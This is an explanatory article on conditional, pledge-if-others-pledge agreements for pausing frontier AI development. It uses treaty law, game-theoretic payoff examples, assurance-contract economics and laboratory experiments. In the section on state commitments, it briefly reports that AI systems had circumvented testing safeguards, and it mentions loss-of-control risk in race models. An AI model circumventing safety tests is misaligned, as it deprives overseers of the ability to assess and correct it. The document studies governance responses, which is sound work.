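# Assurance contracts and pledge-if-others-pledge mechanisms for an AI pause

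## What a conditional pause pledge is

A conditional pause pledge is a state's commitment to stop or cap frontier AI development that binds only once a stated number or set of other states has made the same commitment. Economists call this kind of arrangement an assurance contract, an agreement under which nobody has to contribute unless enough people agree to. Crowdfunding sites work this way, since a backer pays only if the project reaches its funding goal. It is an open question whether such pledges change what governments want to do or only publicize what they already intended.

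Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Developers train such a model by adjusting billions of numbers inside it to fit a huge body of data. The amount of arithmetic this takes, called training compute, is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) explains why so many proposals regulate training compute. More compute tends to go with more capable models, and it comes from physical chips with a concentrated supply chain, so outsiders have some chance of finding and measuring it. A pause can be a halt to all new frontier training or a cap on the compute that any one training run may use. Neither has to affect models already in use.

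People who want a pause mostly argue that safety methods have fallen behind. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, sees "significant limitations" in current methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems. A pause would give safety research time to catch up. But a state that pauses alone gives up revenue and perhaps military advantage, and it gains little safety because the system it fears may be built elsewhere. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, list global competition, the profit motive and the opposition of US President Donald Trump among the obstacles to a slowdown.

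### The five parts of a pledge

International lawyers have an invented country, Ruritania, for examples. Suppose Ruritania has two frontier AI companies and its government publishes this text:

> Ruritania will allow no training run above 10²⁶ operations on its territory or by companies based there. This obligation begins ninety days after the United States, China and any eight other states have ratified the same text. Every party will report the AI chips in its large data centres each quarter and will admit inspectors from the other parties. The obligation lasts three years. It ends early for all parties if inspectors find that a party has exceeded the cap and that party does not stop within sixty days.

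A reader can analyze any conditional pause pledge by asking who it binds, what activates it, what it then requires, what counts as evidence, and how it ends.

The pledge binds Ruritania, but companies do the training, so the government needs a law that lets it stop them. The text covers both territory and nationality because a Ruritanian company could rent computers abroad and a foreign company could rent them in Ruritania. It still leaves a gap, because a military laboratory might argue that it is not a company and move its work to an ally's territory. Scholefield and colleagues want their proposed treaty to cover both civilian and military models.

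The activation condition is the event that makes signed pledges binding. Ruritania's condition requires signatures from two named states and a minimum number of countries overall. If it didn't name those states, ten countries with no frontier companies could trigger the pause, and Ruritania would have to stop while the leading AI countries continued.

The pledge requires a cap of 10²⁶ operations, ten times the level above which the European Union's AI Act classes a general-purpose model as carrying systemic risk. Proposals for international agreements usually set lower caps. Scholefield and colleagues found thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ in the literature of early 2025, a ten-thousandfold range, so two governments could both endorse "a pause" and mean very different limits. A fixed cap also becomes looser each year, because improved algorithms let developers build a more capable model with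 the same compute. One draft treaty in their review has the parties meet at least once a year to reset the threshold, and two other researchers would revise it as often as every couple of months. Ruritania's text has no provision for revising the cap, which is a defect over three years.

Ruritania needs evidence that the other states have ratified and that they are obeying. Ratification is easy to check because there is a public list. Scholefield and colleagues sort the methods for checking compliance into four groups and rank them by feasibility. Customs and financial records are the most feasible, followed by remote sensing of data centres (by satellite, for example), inspections, and monitoring devices in the chips themselves. This ranking is inconvenient for a pause because customs records can show where the chips went, but showing what they are computing requires monitoring closer to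 the chips.

Ruritania's text has an expiry date and a lapse clause, which ends or loosens everyone's obligations after a stated event such as a party's violation. The text does not let a party withdraw by giving notice, a right many governments would insist on.

### Signature, ratification and entry into force

In that text, "ratified" means that a state has formally consented to be bound by the treaty. A state normally signs a large treaty first, which approves the wording and signals that it means to join, but in most such treaties does not yet commit it to the terms. A government usually ratifies only after its legislature has agreed, and an American president needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting. The treaty becomes law for the states that have ratified it when it enters into force. Treaties with many members often have a minimum participation rule, which delays entry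 into force until enough states have ratified.

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets out these steps, is itself an example. Negotiators adopted it in 1969, but it could not take effect until thirty-five states had joined, which happened in 1980. The United States signed it in 1970 but has never ratified it.

A conditional pause pledge can be an ordinary treaty with a minimum participation rule, under which an early ratifier isn't bound by the treaty's terms until enough others ratify. It can also be a political declaration, which a head of government can make in an afternoon but no court will enforce. The declaration has the advantage of speed, since waiting eleven years for a treaty to take effect would be a very long time in AI. But the treaty route imposes a duty even during the wait. Under the Vienna Convention, a state that has signed subject to ratification must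 refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, unless it makes clear that it will not join. Lawyers could disagree about whether that duty would forbid a company's rush to finish one enormous training run before the treaty takes effect.

### Wasted sacrifice and free riding

Suppose Ruritania's cabinet agrees that a worldwide pause would be good. It might still let its companies continue AI development for either of two reasons, and a conditional pledge deals with them very differently.

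The cabinet may fear that if Ruritania stops, others will continue and the danger will remain, so its sacrifice will be wasted. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, described the same problem among companies in June 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic calls for global freeze in AI development* (2026), the company thought a worldwide slowdown would "likely be a good thing" but warned that if only one company stopped, its rivals would race ahead. The cabinet may instead hope that others stop while Ruritania continues. This is free riding, which means enjoying a shared benefit while leaving others to make the sacrifice, and here the free rider also gets a chance to take the lead.

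A government may refuse to pause because it fears its rival will continue, or because it wants to win even if its rival stops. Game theorists would write a different payoff table for each motive, but they are hard to tell apart from outside because both lead to refusal. Trump's objections contain some of both. He has rejected calls for a pause on the ground that restrictions would give China an edge, according to The News International's *Anthropic CEO's global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026). In September he had expressed the second motive, saying that the United States was ahead and that "whoever wins AI, wins", as Castillo and Chan (2026) reported in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*. A pledge that bound the United States only after China had joined would partly address the first motive but not the second.

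The pledge's design removes most of the fear that a pause would be wasted. Ruritania would not have to pause alone, because it has no obligation until the United States, China and eight other states have taken on the same one. Those states could still ratify and then cheat, so the pledge includes reporting and inspection terms.

Free riding is harder to prevent. Suppose the United States, China and eight other states ratify, and the pause begins without Ruritania. Ruritania is then protected from everyone else's models but may train whatever it likes, and nothing in the text gives it a reason to join. The drafters could have required Ruritania's ratification before the pause could begin. That works for a handful of indispensable states, but it gives each of them a veto. The drafters could also have penalized states that stay out. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal by Robert Trager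 and others in which an international body certifies states that meet common standards, and certified states restrict trade in AI products with the rest. A state that has joined may be tempted to cheat secretly. The lapse clause limits what it can gain, because the others may resume training if they discover the cheating, but this also means that one cheater can end the pause for all ten.

Some campaigners ask for action with no such condition. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026), writing as head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, called on every country to immediately halt work on the most dangerous capabilities. He singled out recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. A government could act on this today if it were convinced that its own models are the danger, but it has much less reason to if it mainly fears other people's models.

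### Other proposals called "conditional"

Two well-known proposals share the adjective, and neither depends on how many others have signed.

An if-then commitment depends on what a model can do. In the general form described by a 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, a developer whose model has a certain capability delays deployment or development until certain protections are in place. The primer's example of such a capability, or "tripwire", is the ability to coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. A developer whose model reaches the tripwire may release it only if a determined user would reliably fail to extract such advice, and may store it only if terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal it. A developer that cannot meet those terms should not even keep the model, which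 in practice probably means pausing when the warning signs appear. By 2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published such frameworks, and sixteen companies had said they would.

This rule is attractive because people can accept it without agreeing about when the danger will come. Someone who expects the capability next year can accept it, and so can someone who never expects it, since the doubter thinks it will require little more than some testing. The problem for a pause is that the rule doesn't depend on what rivals do. The leading developer will probably reach the tripwire first and have to stop while the others close the gap. The company that keeps its word would again make a wasted sacrifice, and at the worst time for it.

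The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works on threats to humanity's survival, summarizes the Conditional AI Safety Treaty as a proposal to pause AI when safety institutes determine that the risks have become unacceptable. In the full version, by Scholefield and colleagues, governments would agree on a compute threshold, which the institutes would set and revise. The institutes or other public bodies would test each model above the threshold at intervals during its development, with access to at least some of its inner workings. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, the member states would have to make sure that development of that model paused. Accredited private auditors would check the developer's security and management, and cloud companies would report how much compute their customers use.

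The pledge then depends on the test results, and Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that testing is an immature science. They cite the British institute's view that tests cannot certify a system as safe. Testing also poses a political problem, because some tests need security clearance and deep access to the model. An institute may be able to run these tests only on models from its own country, and the other institutes would have to accept its results. An American pause could then depend on an American institute ruling against an American company, and China would have to trust the result. The United States would likewise have to trust a Chinese institute's ruling on a Chinese model.

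Scholefield and colleagues think the treaty would need the United States and China as members to be effective, but their provisions do not set how many states must join before any of them has to act. A conditional pause pledge sets that number, so it could be combined with the treaty. For example, Ruritania could promise to accept the institutes' verdicts once the United States, China and eight others had promised the same. Because such a pledge might never require anyone to stop, it would probably be easier to sign than a flat cap, but it would reassure the other signatories less.

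### What states have offered so far

No government appears to have made a conditional pause pledge as of 8 December 2026. Governments have instead signed mild commitments that apply regardless of who else joins.

On 21 September Finland and Norway launched an appeal for human control of the most advanced models. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) mentions AI systems that had circumvented testing safeguards. The signatories want mandatory testing and possibly an international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026), but neither is a pause. The number of signatories is uncertain. The Finnish announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), counts 22 leaders from 20 countries at the launch, while Stanciuc counts 21 countries and the European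 Commission, and Aguirre counts 22 countries. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and the Commission is not a country, which may explain part of the discrepancy. The exact count hardly matters for a declaration, but it could determine whether anyone had to stop under a pledge that activates at a given number of signatories.

Governments and AI companies met again on 9 November over a Paris declaration. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) opens by affirming a common responsibility to build advanced AI that is safe and widely available. According to Teige's *Finland's AI Safety Push* (2026), participants pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents. Neither pledge requires them to slow development. Later that month, the British prime minister, Andy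 Burnham, asked nations to agree that humans must always retain control over AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). His proposal included no limit on training. In September, Burnham had offered Britain as an "honest broker" for global AI standards at the United Nations, a few hours after Trump told the same assembly that he would resist attempts to rein in the technology, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*.

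On 6 December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed a pause by the American industry alone but backed a global one that included China (AsiaOne, *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does too*, 2026). Two days later, a Bloomberg reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether China would agree to such a coordinated slowdown (Yicai, *中方是否支持各国协作讨论暂停AI开发的有关机制？*, 2026). The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, replied that the ministry had noted the remarks, that AI governance needs genuine multilateralism, and that China supports in-depth discussion of AI safety at the United Nations. She neither accepted nor rejected the idea. To turn that answer into a conditional pledge, Beijing would have to name a limit on Chinese training and the countries whose commitment would bring that limit into effect.

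## How an assurance contract changes each state's incentives

An assurance contract can remove the fear of a wasted sacrifice without removing the temptation to free ride. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, separates the two problems using the example of a town on a flood plain, where a six-foot dike will hold back the river but a lower one is useless. Economists call such a dike a threshold public good, a benefit open to all that is provided only if contributions reach a minimum.

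### The flooded town

Each resident decides whether to help build the dike without knowing what the others will do. Tabarrok gives payoffs for three versions of the town, which differ in what the mayor has promised. The table shows one resident's payoffs and treats everyone else as a block.

| The resident | The others | No contract | Work starts if enough people agree | Work starts only if everyone agrees |
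|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays home | Stay home | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Helps | Stay home | −100 | 0 | 0 |
| Stays home | Help | 950 | 950 | 0 |
| Helps | Help | 900 | 900 | 900 |

Without a contract, each resident does better by staying home, whatever the others do. If the others stay home too, a resident who helps wastes effort worth 100. If they help, they build the dike without him and he saves 50 by staying home. Every resident can reason this way, so nobody helps and the town floods, although each would have had 900 if all had helped.

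Tabarrok then imagines a town whose residents would never knowingly free ride but don't know that their neighbours share this scruple. This town may also flood, because even conscientious people don't want to work on a dike that will fail.

The mayor can help these people by announcing that work will start only if enough volunteers come to the town hall. Nobody can then waste any effort, so the −100 becomes 0. But a resident still saves 50 by staying home, so a selfish one will leave the work to others. The announcement is enough only if residents have a conscience or fear their neighbours' disapproval.

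If the mayor instead says that work won't start unless everyone in town agrees, the 950 also becomes 0. A resident who stays home now prevents the dike from being built and loses 900. Everyone helping is now a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by changing only their own choice.

### A pause among five states

Suppose that five identical states are all training frontier models, and that each gets a payoff of 0 from the present race. Each state that pauses makes all five safer, which is worth 3 to each of them, but the pausing state loses 8. A state that pauses alone therefore gets 3 − 8 = −5. If all five pause, each gets 15 − 8 = 7. Without a contract, none will pause, because pausing leaves a state 5 worse off however many others have paused.

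Each state can now sign a conditional pause pledge with a threshold of five, four or three signatures. The next table gives one state's payoff from signing and from refusing.

| How many of the other four sign | Threshold of 5: sign / refuse | Threshold of 4: sign / refuse | Threshold of 3: sign / refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 2 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| 3 | 0 / 0 | 4 / 0 | 4 / 9 |
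| 4 | 7 / 0 | 7 / 12 | 7 / 12 |

With a threshold of five, a state that expects the other four to sign gets 7 by joining them and nothing by refusing. It can't free ride because its refusal cancels the pause. This works only if the state believes that the other four would go back to racing, even though they could gain 4 each by pausing without it.

With a threshold of four, the same state gets 12 by staying out and 7 by signing, because the pause goes ahead either way. In the stable outcome, four states pause and get 4 each, while the fifth stays out and gets 12. Together the five gain 28, compared with 35 if all paused. With a threshold of three, the three signatories get 1 each, the two outsiders get 9 each, and the total falls to 21. With a threshold of two, signatories would be worse off than in the race, so no state would sign.

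A lower threshold can make a pause less likely, because every state would like to be an outsider and the states have to settle who gets to be one. Suppose they can't, and each signs with the same probability, chosen so that no state gains by changing its own. With a threshold of four, each signs 76 percent of the time and the pause begins 66 percent of the time. With a threshold of three, those figures fall to 22 and 7 percent. At that lower threshold, signing raises a state's payoff by 1 if exactly two others sign but lowers it by 5 if three or four do, so a cautious government waits for the others.

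A penalty on outsiders would also remove the free riding. In this example, it would have to reduce the payoff of a state that stays out by more than 5 and apply only once the pause is in force. The trade restrictions that Trager and others have proposed could serve as this penalty. Tabarrok similarly argues that if only those who accepted the contract may cross a toll bridge, nobody gains by refusing, whatever the threshold.

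### Why "nobody signs" remains an equilibrium

With a threshold of five, signing can never hurt a state and might bring it 7. Yet if no other state signs, one signature achieves nothing, so no state gains by adding its own. The same is true if one, two or three states have signed. The five can sign or refuse in 32 combinations, of which 26 are stable failures and only one is a stable success. In the other five combinations a single state is holding out, and it would gain by joining. (Tabarrok counts more than 33 million equilibria for a town of 25 people, but he wrongly includes the cases with a single holdout.)

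If signing carries a small burden, outcomes in which only some states sign and the pledge fails are no longer stable, because each signatory would have been better off not signing. The only stable outcomes left are that all states sign or that none do. But the burden also makes it harder to move away from the outcome where none sign. A state that expected the pledge to fail used to be indifferent to signing. Now it has a reason to refuse, and its refusal confirms the other states' pessimism.

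If the act of signing lowers a state's payoff by 0.1, the state should sign only if it sees at least a 1.4 percent chance that all the others will. If the other four decide independently, each has to be about 35 percent likely to sign for the chance to be that high. If the act of signing lowers the payoff by 1, each has to be about 61 percent likely to sign. Signing does burden governments. It takes legislative time, angers their own AI companies and, under the Vienna Convention, places a limited duty on them before the treaty is in force.

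### What economists have proved

*Participation and the provision of discrete public goods* (Palfrey and Rosenthal, 1984) analyzes the general version of the dike problem. In the game, as restated in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game* (Nöldeke and Peña, 2020), identical players who all know the cost, benefit and threshold decide simultaneously whether to make a fixed contribution. Palfrey and Rosenthal proved that it is an equilibrium for exactly the required number to contribute. Each contributor is then pivotal, meaning that the project would fail without that contribution.

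This holds whether or not contributors to a failed project get their money back. A conditional pause pledge works like a contribution with a refund, because nobody pauses until enough have signed. Palfrey and Rosenthal found that refunds add equilibria and remove none. Without a refund, people who contributed to a failed project would wish they had kept their money. Refunds remove that regret, so an outcome in which some people contribute, but too few for the project to succeed, can be an equilibrium. But when players choose at random, refunds raise the expected number of contributors.

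Their result is less reassuring for a pause than for a dike. Stopping at the threshold is efficient for a six-foot dike because further contributions add nothing. But in the five-state example, the last state's pause is worth 15 to the group and costs 8, so a threshold of four loses a net gain of 7. Nöldeke and Peña also show that if the threshold stays fixed, the chance of success falls as the group grows, at least in the best equilibrium in which all players behave alike. They prove this for contributions without refunds, and for contributions with refunds when the cost is low enough. So inviting more states to join a pledge that still needs only four signatures could make the pause less likely to begin.

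Bagnoli and Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public Goods*, use the example of a streetlight to which people can contribute any amount. If the contributions cover its cost, the collector buys it, and otherwise everyone gets a refund. Everyone knows how much the light is worth to everyone else. Suppose it costs 1 and is worth 0.6 to each of two neighbours. Both offering nothing is a Nash equilibrium, because neither would pay the whole cost alone. Bagnoli and Lipman rule it out by discarding any strategy that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse, then requiring each remaining choice to make sense even if others occasionally make mistakes. The remaining outcomes are exactly the core, the set of outcomes that no group of people could improve on by themselves. Whenever the light is worth more to the neighbours combined than it costs, they buy it and nobody pays more than it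 is worth to them.

The same reasoning favours a unanimous pause. If the threshold is all five states and signing itself doesn't reduce a state's payoff, refusing is never better than signing and is sometimes worse, so all five should sign. But if signing reduces a state's payoff by even 0.1, this argument no longer holds, because refusing is then better whenever the pledge is going to fail.

Bagnoli and Lipman also show why an all-or-nothing condition is useful. Suppose two neighbours each value a first streetlight at 1 and a second at 0.7, and that one light costs 1 and two cost 2.3. They ought to buy both. But if they have offered 2.3 between them, one of them is giving at least 1.15 and can give 1 less while losing only the second light, which is worth 0.7 to that person. An AI pause has the same weakness if negotiators will accept a slightly looser compute cap whenever one state offers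 a slightly smaller sacrifice. Bagnoli and Lipman avoid this by collecting for one light at a time and stopping as soon as a round falls short.

All of this relies on people knowing each other's values. *Discrete Public Goods with Incomplete Information* (Menezes, Monteiro and Temimi, 1998) analyzes the case where they don't. Two people have private values, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the good again costs 1. In the equilibrium the paper describes, someone who values the good at 0.6 pledges about 0.47, hoping the other will pledge more. Two such people fall short by about 0.07 and get nothing, although the good was worth 1.2 to them together. Refunds still help, as laboratory experiments also suggest, but they no longer guarantee an efficient result. Governments considering a pause would face this problem too, since each has a reason to understate how much it fears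 the race.

### Paying the signatories if a pledge fails

Tabarrok's answer to self-fulfilling pessimism is the dominant assurance contract, an assurance contract that also pays signers if too few people sign. An entrepreneur offers it to N people and announces a threshold K, a price S and a failure payment F. If fewer than K people sign, the entrepreneur pays each signer F. If K or more sign, each signer pays S and the entrepreneur produces the good, which is worth V to each of the N people, including those who didn't sign.

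Suppose K equals N and S is less than V. If all the other states accept, a state earns V − S by accepting and nothing by refusing, because one refusal makes the contract fail. If any other state refuses, accepting earns F and refusing still earns nothing. Accepting is better in both cases, so it is a dominant strategy, and "nobody accepts" is no longer an equilibrium.

In the five-state pause, V is 15 and the sacrifice of 8 takes the place of S. With a failure payment of 0.5 and the same signing cost of 0.1, a state that signs now gets 6.9 if everyone else signs and 0.4 if anyone refuses. The payment only has to exceed the cost of signing, and if the states respond as predicted, the sponsor never has to pay it. Tabarrok compares this to a promise to repay bank depositors in full, which prevents the bank run that would make the promise expensive to keep.

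The payment does not reduce free riding when K is less than N. With a threshold of four, a state that expects the other four to sign still prefers the 12 it gets by staying out to the 7 it gets by signing, and it does not expect to receive a payment made only if the pledge fails. Tabarrok's contract still encourages a state to sign when it expects the pledge to fall short.

The result also weakens if states don't know how much the others value a pause. Tabarrok models this by giving each person a private value drawn at random. People accept if their value is above some cutoff, and the entrepreneur picks the most profitable terms. In his simplest case, all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely and the good costs nothing to produce, so it is always worth providing. The entrepreneur then requires about half the group to accept, each person accepts with probability one-half, and the contract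 succeeds only half the time.

In that case the failure payment isn't small either, because in a large group F has to be about as large as S. Success is much more likely if people have similar values. For a hundred people whose values cluster around the middle, Tabarrok reports a probability above 99 percent, although his own figures work out closer to 90 percent. The one-half chance of success also reflects the entrepreneur's pursuit of profit. A sponsor who only wanted a pause could accept a loss and offer terms that succeed more often.

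It is hard to see who that sponsor would be. Tabarrok's entrepreneur risks paying F because success brings in S from every signatory, but nobody collects the revenue and military advantage that a state gives up by pausing. The sponsor would need another reason to put up the money. Countries without frontier AI companies might have one, since they would get the safety while giving up little, and rich philanthropists might too. The sponsor would probably have to place the money in escrow, because Tabarrok assumes an enforceable contract and governments may not share a court they trust.

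The size of the payment is also a problem. A token payment might cover the trouble of signing for a small state, but it would hardly influence the United States or China. Most sponsors could not afford a payment comparable to the cost of a pause, and one that large would attract insincere signatures. A state that dislikes the pause could sign for the money if it were confident that another state would refuse. Tabarrok's analysis includes this outcome, in which the price is higher than the good is worth, K − 1 people accept (one short of the threshold), the contract fails, and the entrepreneur pays each of them. With five states and a threshold of five, four could collect the payment.

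A sponsor could instead pay if the pledge succeeds. Menezes and colleagues mention a governor of Wisconsin who pledged $27 million towards a $72 million basketball arena on condition that private donors gave the rest. A success payment makes the pause more attractive, so it could win over a state that would rather race than join a unanimous pause. A failure payment can't do that, because it rewards the state only when the pause doesn't happen.

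### When a state would refuse a unanimous pause

The argument so far assumes that every state prefers a unanimous pause to a race. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) describes a game between two governments in which each does best by breaking out while its rival pauses, next best if both pause, worse if both race, and worst if it waits while its rival advances. Refusing the agreement leads to the race, so a government that openly refuses can't break out while its rival pauses. Its decision whether to sign therefore depends only on whether it prefers the joint pause to the race. A government that signs and then advances in secret can still break out.

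States with unequal AI industries may reach different answers when they make that comparison. In a modified version of the five-state example, two leading states each provide a benefit of 6 to every state by pausing and give up 17 to do so, while the other three each provide 1 and give up 2. A unanimous pause still provides each state with a benefit of 15, and the group still has a net gain of 35. But each small state now has a net gain of 13 and each leader a net loss of 2, so the leaders refuse. The small states gain more than enough to compensate them, but a leader that knows this may hold out for much more than 2.

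A prize for finishing first can have the same effect. Suppose the race in the earlier example of five identical states also offered a prize of 20, which a pause would take away. If each state had a one-in-five chance of winning, the race would be worth 4 to it, less than the 7 from a joint pause, so all five would still sign. If one state had an even chance, the race would be worth 10 to it and it would refuse. A prize above 35 would make even five equal contenders refuse, because each would expect to win more than 7.

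However, a pause might only postpone the prize. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a cautious and an accelerated path to AI that can do most human mental work. One of them is certain to build it. The winner receives A and the other country a smaller amount B, and if either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger. If both choose the same path, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to x.

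Accelerating alone therefore brings an expected gain of (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each accelerates whatever the other does. If it is smaller, each will be cautious as long as it expects the other to be. For example, with A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, the gain is 2, so the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if c is 1 but not if c is 3. In both situations, each country is better off by c if both are cautious than if both accelerate, so both should sign a pledge that takes effect only if both sign.

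*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states, one of which may be ahead, competing to build superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly every economically relevant task. A state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control of it. With the value of a safe win set at 1, the paper calculates how bad a loss of control must be for a state to keep pausing while its rival pauses. If the winner takes everything, the two states are level, and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to win, this threshold is about 1.6. If one state leads by enough to have a 73 percent chance of winning, the threshold is about 0.4 for the leader and 2.8 for the laggard. The laggard is more tempted to cheat because it has more to gain from racing while its rival pauses.

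Yet by the same formula, both states always prefer a joint pause to a joint race, however wide the gap. After a joint pause, superintelligence arrives more safely, and each state's chance of winning is unchanged. A pledge that took effect only if both states signed would therefore appeal to both, even where Roussel and colleagues predict a race, provided neither could cheat.

A leading state may doubt that a pause would preserve its lead, because the laggard could use the time to build chip factories, recruit researchers or steal designs. If A = 10 and B = 2, as before, and the leader has an 80 percent chance of winning if both race but only an even chance after a pause, then the pause lowers the leader's expected winnings by 0.3 × 8 = 2.4. The leader will refuse unless it values the added safety at more than that. The laggard gains the same 2.4 on top of the added safety, so its enthusiasm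 for a pause may make the leader suspicious.

Rivalry over relative position can be even harder to overcome. If two governments care only about the gap between them, anything one gains from a pause is a loss to the other, so they can't both want it. Trump's remark about winning AI comes close to this view. A danger that threatens both governments gives them a shared interest in avoiding it, but only to the extent that each believes in the danger.

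*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that even the winner of a race faces substantial risks, so a country would rather see nobody race than race alone. This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate. States with these preferences would have no reason to free ride, so a pledge would only need to reassure each state that the others will stop.

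Whether a government sees a stag hunt or a prize depends largely on how likely it thinks a safe outcome is. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calculates the payoff from deploying first when the winner takes everything as the prize times the chance that the system is safe, minus the loss from a catastrophe times the chance that it is not, minus the investment. Suppose the prize is 100, the loss from a catastrophe is 200 and the investment is 5. A government that puts the chance of safety at 60 percent expects to lose 25 by winning the race, while one that puts it at 80 percent expects to gain 35 and would reject a unanimous pause that offered it less.

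## What experiments on conditional and threshold contributions found

Economists test predictions like these by having volunteers, usually students, play the games for real money. The results can help show how people behave when everyone would gain from cooperating, and whether a conditional offer gets more of them to contribute than a plain request does. They don't show whether a government would prefer a joint pause to a race, because the experimenter sets the payoffs.

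### How many people match others' contributions

Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, measured conditional cooperation, the willingness to contribute only if others do. They put 44 students in Zurich into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens to keep or put into a common project. Each token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to every member, so it earned the group 1.6 but left its contributor 0.6 worse off. Each student therefore earned most by giving nothing, whatever the others did, even though all four would finish with 32 tokens if everyone gave everything, compared with 20 if no one gave anything.

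Each student chose how many tokens to contribute and also filled in a table showing how many they would give if the other three gave an average of 0 tokens, 1 token and so on up to 20. A die roll then picked one member of each group, and the computer set that member's contribution by applying their table to what the other three had given. Any row could cost real money, so students had a reason to answer honestly. They played only once, so they couldn't profit from building a reputation.

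Of the 44 students, half gave more when the others gave more. Only four of these conditional cooperators matched the others exactly, and most gave somewhat less than the others did. Thirteen students, about 30 percent, gave nothing, however much the others gave. Six roughly matched the others up to 10 tokens and then gave less as the others gave more. The remaining three fitted none of these patterns.

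That small shortfall is enough to make cooperation decline over time. In *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, Fischbacher and Gächter (2009) repeated the measurement with 140 students and classed 55 percent as conditional cooperators and 23 percent as free riders. The same students also played ten rounds in groups that changed every round, and contributions fell in all six sessions. Simulations based on the students' answers showed that contributions would fall even if everyone were a conditional cooperator who only partly matched the others. For example, if each person gives 90 percent of what the others gave on average in the previous round, a group that starts at 10 tokens each is below 4 by the tenth round.

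An informal pause could erode in the same way. If every government let its companies train models slightly larger than it believed the others were training, the limit would gradually rise even though no government wanted a race. A written cap is more stable because it stays fixed when one party slightly exceeds it, although the parties still have to enforce it.

The free riders are a reason not to rely on goodwill. A group of five people drawn at random from a population like Fischbacher and Gächter's has a 73 percent chance of including at least one person who never contributes. A unanimous threshold gives such people a selfish reason to sign. We can learn little about governments from the shares themselves, since they come from a sample of Zurich students.

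### Refunds and refund bonuses

People tend to contribute more under a money-back guarantee than in response to an open-ended appeal, according to the review of earlier work in *Supporting Private Provision of Ecosystem Services through Contracts*. The guarantee comes with a threshold and the appeal doesn't, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the guarantee. Fischbacher, Schudy and Teyssier (2012) cite six studies in which groups reached the efficient outcome less often when their members valued the public good differently. One of the six is Bagnoli and McKee's *Voluntary Contribution Games* (1991), an early test of money-back guarantees.

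"Refund bonus" is a newer name for the failure payment in Tabarrok's dominant assurance contract. In an early laboratory test, Cason and Zubrickas (2017) found that a bonus generally did not significantly improve on a refund alone, except in some settings and rounds, according to *Supporting Private Provision of Ecosystem Services through Contracts*.

Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021) found in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding* that crowdfunding succeeded more often when the bonus was reserved for people who contributed early. The published success rates were 44 percent with a refund alone and 61 and 67 percent under two versions of the bonus, as quoted in *Alex Tabarrok advocates for crowdfunding systems*. An early bonus might be useful for a treaty, since governments are tempted to wait and see who else signs.

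The same three economists have since tested bonuses in a game where a buyer needs several owners to sell, but an owner who refuses can earn more than those who accept. Each owner therefore wants the deal to succeed but would prefer that the others sell. In the second half of the sessions, the number of sales was 35 percent higher with the bonus and groups reached the threshold nearly twice as often, according to the abstract, which Tabarrok published in Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026).

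A pause that needs only some of the frontier states has the same structure, but the size of the improvement depends heavily on the payoffs. In the earlier example of five identical states that all sign with the same probability, paying each signatory 1 if the pledge fails would raise the chance of reaching a threshold of four from 66 percent to only about 70 percent.

*Supporting Private Provision of Ecosystem Services through Contracts* also reports a field trial, in which the public good was a ten-acre hayfield whose farmer would delay the harvest so that bobolinks, a declining grassland bird, could nest there. In the laboratory, groups provided the public good significantly more often when contributors to a failed project received a payment on top of their refund. The field results were in the same direction, but the trial was too small to be conclusive. They suggested that a large payment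 may reduce contributions from people who care little about the birds and increase contributions from people who care a lot. A sponsor of a pause would have to guess how much each government cared about it before choosing the payment.

### When players vote on the threshold

McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2011), in *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, built a game that resembles treaty-making more closely. Seventy-two people played 20 rounds in fixed groups of six. Each round began with a vote on how many members an agreement would need. Players had a minute to change their votes while watching the others' votes, and the most popular number became the minimum. Each player then decided whether to join while a running count showed how many others had joined or refused. If the agreement reached the minimum, every member paid 10 towards the public good, and otherwise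 nobody paid.

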